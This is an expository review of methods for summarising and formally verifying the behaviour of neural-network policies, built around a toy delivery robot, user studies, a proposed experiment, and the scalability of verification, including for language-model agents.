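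On Mountain Car, 98% of the students correctly predicted the action in a given state, and 80% correctly predicted the number of steps. Confidence rose for 21 of 44 students (47.7%) and fell for eight. On Gridworld, a simpler task, it rose for 15 of 51 (29.4%) and fell for ten. The abstract's figure for students who became more confident, 68.2%, matches neither task's table. Liu and colleagues describe no comparison group, so some students might have become more confident simply by spending time on the task.

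Students' confidence was a poor guide to what they knew. On Gridworld, only 55% of the 31 students who gave themselves the highest confidence rating at the start got the number of steps right, while all nine who started with a rating of 1 did. Liu and colleagues suspect that the confident students relied on their own idea of the task instead of consulting the graph.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann found that readers of formal statements were overconfident too. They gave 62 people sets of logical constraints on an agent's behaviour in a game of capture the flag, and asked whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the constraints even when these were inadequate, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. People familiar with formal methods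 were particularly overconfident. The predicates in a policy predicate abstraction are simpler than these constraints, but readers have to combine them with the arrows to work out what can happen over many steps, so they could make similar mistakes.

Other studies have used different measures. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* groups states by how the policy moves between them, marks intermediate goals, and compares explanations by how well they help people predict the policy's behaviour. *ATA* reports that its graphs improved the accuracy of people's predictions by 35.7% on average. Some of that improvement may come from the training, which could make the policy itself easier to predict. Wai, Geng and colleagues summarised the actions of agents in the video game StarCraft as strategies, and people found the explanations comprehensible at various levels of detail. That study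 measured how explainable the strategies seemed, which may differ from how much people learned.

None of these studies used a summary computed by a solver, or compared a fixed summary with one that readers could refine. The "what if" tool was interactive, but it changed the agent's action and did not split groups. In the Sokoban experiment, students received more detail after they failed, not when they asked for it. Bayani and Mitsch tested refinement on request, but with simulated users.

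### A study that would test zooming

To test whether zooming helps, researchers could compare three groups of participants:

- The coarse group sees a small fixed graph.
- The zooming group starts with the same graph and can split any group or have the program check any path.
- The matched group sees a fixed graph that is the final result of one zooming participant's refinements.

The matched group is needed because zooming gives people both more detail and control over it. If the zooming group did better than the coarse group, the extra detail alone could be the reason. Comparing the zooming group with the matched group shows whether choosing the detail oneself helps. All participants should be able to click on an arrow to see its witness, so that the zooming group has no other advantage.

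Blocksworld with four blocks would be a suitable task because it is easy to explain, and the 2023 program proved one policy for it safe in under nine seconds. The delivery robot could serve as a practice example, followed by a short quiz on what an arrow does and doesn't mean. The researchers should compute the graphs in advance so that slow solvers don't affect the results.

Each participant would examine six policies, in random order:

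| Policies | Opening graph | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | no path to an unsafe group | safe |
| 2 | a path to an unsafe group, but spurious | safe |
| 2 | a path to an unsafe group | unsafe |

The coarse graph proves that the policies in the first row are safe, but it can't show whether the other four are. A careful reader in the coarse group would get the first two right and guess the rest, averaging four out of six. With enough refinement, a reader in the zooming group could get all six right.

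For each policy, participants would have eight minutes for two tasks, fault-finding and prediction. In fault-finding, they decide whether the policy can ever put too many blocks on the table and, if so, name a starting arrangement from which it does. In prediction, they are given a starting arrangement and say what the policy will do next and whether it will put a particular block on the table again before it finishes. The researchers can check the predictions by running the policy. The time limit should be the same for everyone, so that time spent refining the summary counts against zooming.

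Participants would also rate their confidence in each yes-or-no answer, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Misplaced confidence is the average confidence minus the share of right answers, so someone who is 90% confident on average and right 70% of the time scores 20 percentage points. The researchers should also report how often people are wrong when they are at least 90% confident, separately for false alarms and missed faults. In the coarse group, confidence should be close to 50% for the four undecided policies. If it is much higher, people are either treating possible paths as real or ignoring them.

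In the study by Siu and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across participants. If the variation here is similar, 63 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level. The whole study would need 189 participants for about an hour each.

If the zooming and matched groups did equally well, and both did better than the coarse group, a tool could choose the level of detail for its readers. If the matched group did best, the time readers spent refining would outweigh the benefit of choosing the detail themselves. The most worrying result would be a zooming group that was more confident than the others but no more accurate, because those readers would trust or distrust the policy for no good reason.

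## What a summary of behaviour leaves out

The graph leaves out some facts about the delivery robot, so a reader who interprets every arrow correctly can still be wrong about it. Most of these facts would still be missing if the reader split every group into single states. To find them, we have to test the network, the robot or the environment model directly.

### Two networks with the same graph

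The robot's network from the earlier calculations has one hidden neuron, h = max(0, b − 1), and picks Go when h is above 0.5. Another network might have two hidden neurons, p = max(0, x + b) and q = max(0, x), and output p − q for Go and a constant 1.5 for Charge. Since x and b are never negative, p − q equals b, so this network also picks Go exactly when b is at least 2. The two networks choose the same action in all 36 states, so they have the same graph for every set of predicates and every start condition.

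The difference matters when something unexpected happens, for example if the position sensor breaks and always reports −3. The one-neuron network doesn't use the position, so the robot behaves as before. In the two-neuron network, q becomes 0 and p becomes b − 3 (or 0, if that is negative). The network now picks Go only when b = 5, so the robot recharges before every move unless its battery is full.

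We can detect such differences by giving the network inputs outside the ranges in the model, or by switching off a neuron and repeating the runs. The two-neuron network would strand the robot from three of its four permitted starts if q were switched off.

Neural networks can also learn different procedures for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found this in networks that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 + 5 gives 3.

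### Starts that the condition excludes

A robot that starts at x = 0 with b = 1 charges twice. The graph for the permitted starts correctly rules out a second charge, but it doesn't cover this delivery.

A simple safeguard is to check the first state of every delivery against the start condition. Checking that the state belongs to a group in the graph isn't enough, because (0,1) and the permitted starts all count as "travelling".

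We can also widen the start condition to see which conclusions still hold. If the robot may start in any of the 25 travelling states, it still always arrives, and it still charges at most once unless it starts in (0,1). So as long as the battery isn't empty, (0,1) is the only unusual start the owner needs to worry about, and only if a second charge matters.

Another approach ignores start states and looks for every state in which the policy makes an unsafe choice. Marzari and colleagues write this set as

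Γ = {s ∈ X | f(s) ∈ Y}

where X is the set of states to examine, f is the network and Y is the set of unsafe outputs. For the robot, an unsafe choice is Go with b = 1 and x ≤ 3, and Γ is empty. For larger networks, finding the exact set can be slow. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one found about 90% of the set in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

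Researchers who lack a usable environment model can train a model and use it to search for troublesome states. Milani and colleagues describe a method by Rupprecht and co-authors that trains a model to generate new states, then looks for those where the agent's own estimate of its performance is low. This search can reveal problems, but it may also miss some, so it can't show that the agent has none.

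### When the environment model is wrong

Suppose every Go uses two units of battery, although the model assumes one. The policy is unchanged, but the runs are now very different.

| Start | Real run | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b = 2 | (0,2) (1,0) | stranded |
| b = 3 | (0,3) (1,1) (1,5) (2,3) (3,1) (3,5) (4,3) (5,1) | arrives after two charges |
| b = 4 | (0,4) (1,2) (2,0) | stranded |
| b = 5 | (0,5) (1,3) (2,1) (2,5) (3,3) (4,1) (4,5) (5,3) | arrives after two charges |

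The robot gets stranded when it begins from two of its four permitted starts, even though the graph for the original model has no "stranded" group. An owner who tested it only with a full battery would never see this.

But even those tests reveal the error in the model. The first Go from (0,5) should lead to (1,4) but leads to (1,3). A monitoring program has to compare exact states to detect this. If it only checked that each move had an arrow in the graph with the groups "travelling" and "arrived", it would not detect a problem until a robot was stranded, because (1,4) and (1,3) are both in the "travelling" group.

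An owner who doesn't know how many units Go uses can model it as using either one or two. The graph then has an arrow from travelling to stranded, with (0,2) as a witness. A policy that charged at b ≤ 2 would be safe under this model, because it would always have at least three units when it chose Go.

Allowing for more uncertainty makes a proof more widely applicable but harder to obtain. Marzari and colleagues consider it an open question whether guarantees should apply to the policy alone, to the policy together with its environment, or to a set of possible environments.

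### Variables and memory outside the state

Large groups can hide important differences between states, such as how many steps are left before arrival. To find them, we can run the policy from several states in the same group and compare the results. If the results differ in a way that matters to the reader, the group needs another predicate.

No predicate on x and b can help if the difference depends on something else. Suppose Go uses two units of battery only when the parcel is heavy, and the model has no variable for weight. In the recordings, Go from (0,5) sometimes leads to (1,4) and sometimes to (1,3). This could be chance, so the next step is to check whether the outcome depends on something measurable, such as the parcel's weight. If the network also receives the weight as an input, the recordings may also show two different actions in the same state.

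The policy may also have a memory, although the definition that Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann use doesn't allow for one. Suppose the robot's network stores one bit, which changes from 0 to 1 when the robot charges. The network picks Charge if b ≤ 1 and the bit is 0, and otherwise picks Go. This policy produces the same four runs as before from the four permitted starts. A program that computed the graph with the bit fixed at 0 would also produce the same graph as before.

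Suppose nobody resets the bit between deliveries. The first delivery goes as expected, but on the second the robot never charges, so it gets stranded unless it starts with a full battery. We can detect this by putting the robot in the same state after different histories. In (1,1), it charges on the first delivery and goes on the second.

In this case the solution is to make the bit a third state variable. A typical recurrent network, however, stores a long list of numbers. Marzari and colleagues say such a policy violates a safety requirement if

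∃ h ∈ H*: f(h, o) ∈ Y

where o is the current observation, h is the content of the memory, and H* contains every memory content that some real history can produce. For the robot in (1,1), let Y contain only Go. If someone resets the bit, H* contains only 0 and there is no violation. Otherwise it also contains 1, and there is.

Working out H* is the difficult part for a real network. Marzari and colleagues explain that over-approximations usually include memory contents that no history can produce, which causes false alarms. When a program turns the memory into a finite set of states, the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the memory.

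### Is a description of behaviour an explanation?

Sequeira and Gervasio, who make video summaries of what agents do, write in a footnote that these summaries are not explanations, although they help people interpret behaviour. They add that a trained policy indicates which action is preferable but not why, because the reasons are lost during training.

Cynthia Rudin made a similar objection in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that a simple model can closely match a complicated one while relying on completely different features, and that "summary" is often a less misleading word than "explanation" for such a model. A policy predicate abstraction isn't an approximate copy of the policy, so part of this criticism doesn't apply to it. But the point about features does, because nobody can tell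 from the robot's graph whether its network uses the position.

The philosopher Ned Block imagines a more extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length and looks up its replies. It could talk like an intelligent person, but he argues that it wouldn't be intelligent, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. If he is right, even a complete record of a system's behaviour can leave out something essential about it.

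One reply comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. By this standard, a behaviour summary can be an explanation if it answers the right "what if" questions. The table applies several of these questions to the robot.

| What if… | Answer | Needed to answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
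| the battery were at 2 in (3,1)? | It would go instead of charging | A graph split at b ≥ 2 |
| it started with b = 3 instead of b = 2? | It would charge at x = 2 instead of x = 1 | A graph with position and battery level |
| it went from (4,1)? | It would arrive one step sooner | The environment model |
| the charger filled the battery only to 2? | The run from (0,2) would take nine steps | A new graph from a changed model |
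| the position sensor always reported −3? | It depends on the network | The network itself |
| training had penalised every charge? | Unknown | A new training run |

Some graphs also explain more than others by Woodward's standard. The graph with the groups "travelling" and "arrived" proves that the robot is never stranded, but it explains very little, because a reader can't tell what would have to change for the robot to be stranded. After a split at b ≥ 2, the reader can see that the robot goes only when it has at least two units of battery, and can work out that a policy that went at b = 1 could strand it.

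Some differences inside a system also affect what it would do in situations that don't arise. Suppose a robot, like Block's machine, looks up each action in a stored list, which covers the 24 reachable states with x ≤ 4. It makes the same four runs as the original robot. But if it started in (0,1), it would find no action listed, whereas the original would charge.

This doesn't work for the one-neuron and two-neuron networks, which agree in every state of the model. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing for questions about what happens during a run, such as why the robot stops at x = 2, but not for questions about why the network selects one action over another.

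These two kinds of question are easy to confuse. The graph supports only the statement that the robot charges whenever b = 1 and would have gone if b had been 2. A reader might wrongly conclude that the robot charges in (4,1) because it needs more battery to reach its destination, when it could have arrived without charging. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible explanations with no basis in the agent's actual decision-making can create unfounded trust.

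### How large a policy can programs verify?

The policies in the 2026 study by Vinzent and colleagues still have no memory and only two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each, but the method covers runs of any length.

Researchers in control engineering have verified larger networks, usually for a fixed number of steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability "the central obstacle". They tested their program on 12 standard problems, with up to 12 state variables and a few hundred neurons per controller. It proved the required property on six of the eight problems where the property holds. None of the programs they compared could solve the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking task.

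Some of these results cover only a small range of starting states. For one simulated vehicle, each starting position coordinate could vary by only 0.05. Its controller had 500 hidden neurons, but only 7 of them could switch between active and inactive in the first pass. A behaviour summary usually has to cover a wider range of states, over which more neurons can switch.

The results for images come from a simulated car that has to brake before it hits an obstacle. Its state is its distance from the obstacle and its speed, but the network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image. Verifying this system therefore requires a model of the camera as well as the car. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses small networks that generate the possible images for each state. The paper's own model has separate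 inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof can cover a known range of conditions.

They divided the start states into 10,000 cells and examined up to 238 steps from each. With greyscale images and an existing image generator, the program proved 6,536 cells safe and found unsafe runs from the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. With colour images and their own generator, the program had decided over 80% of the cells after 550 hours.

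For the colour result, they replaced the benchmark's original distance-estimation network with a smaller one that had 98,000 weights. The original has 1.73 million weights and uses attention, the mechanism behind most large language models. It estimated distance more than twice as accurately as the smaller network, but with it the program could prove only 10 cells safe in about 10 hours.

These are among the largest calculations of this kind in 2025 and 2026, but many policies that act on images are much larger. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 49 times as many numbers as one of 32 by 32. A model with seven billion weights is about 4,000 times the size of the attention network. The calculations also produce a verdict for each cell rather than a graph of behaviour, although a map of the safe cells would usefully summarise where the car can start.

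Faster computers can't remove another limit. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their image generator on simulated pictures, and no proof connects its images to those from a real camera. The guarantee depends on the generator, just as the robot's guarantee depends on the assumed cost of Go.

Researchers can avoid analysing the weights of policies that act on text. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe each state in words, prompt a language model for an action, and repeat this for every state the action can lead to. A model checker uses the resulting graph to calculate the exact probability of failure. Gross and colleagues tested models with up to seven billion weights, far more than any network in the studies above. The program could then group the states by any predicates a reader chose.

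The drawback is that the program has to query the model for every reachable state. In the largest completed test, a simplified stock market, this took 678 seconds for 691 states. At this rate, the 11.7 million start states of the Transport problem alone would take over four months, not counting the states they lead to. With another model, which reasons at length before answering, the stock-market test didn't finish within five hours.

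Another result shows that a summary should mark the goal, because a policy can avoid danger without ever reaching it. In a game on a four-by-four grid of slippery ice, four of the five language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained on the game. The fifth had a probability of 0 but could reach only four states. Any route to the goal passes through at least seven squares, so this model never completed the task.

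The method requires the model to give the same answer every time it sees the same description, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds. The method also gives the model no history. Language-model agents usually keep a record of earlier steps, and if that record counts as part of the state, a run may never visit the same state twice. Marzari and colleagues consider these variable-length histories an obstacle to verification, separate from the difficulty of analysing attention.

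### What the network's internals could add

Examining the robot's two networks would show why they respond differently to a broken position sensor. It could also suggest predicates. In the one-neuron network, h is 0 at b = 1 and positive at b = 2, which suggests the predicate b ≥ 2. In the two-neuron network, p represents x + b, the quantity that determines whether the robot will have to charge again.

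The network's choice depends only on the battery, because q cancels the effect of position. Someone who found p might wrongly conclude that the network plans ahead. Finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it as we expect. To test this, researchers have to change the internal values and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and found signs of plans for future moves in its internal values. When they altered these values, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. This kind of work could help identify which parts of a policy's memory belong in a summary.

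Even if we know everything about the network, we also need to know where the robot starts and what its actions do to predict a run. For example, a worn-out charger lengthens the robot's journey without changing the network's weights. If researchers find a rule by studying a sample of inputs, they need a solver or a check of every state to find out whether it has exceptions.
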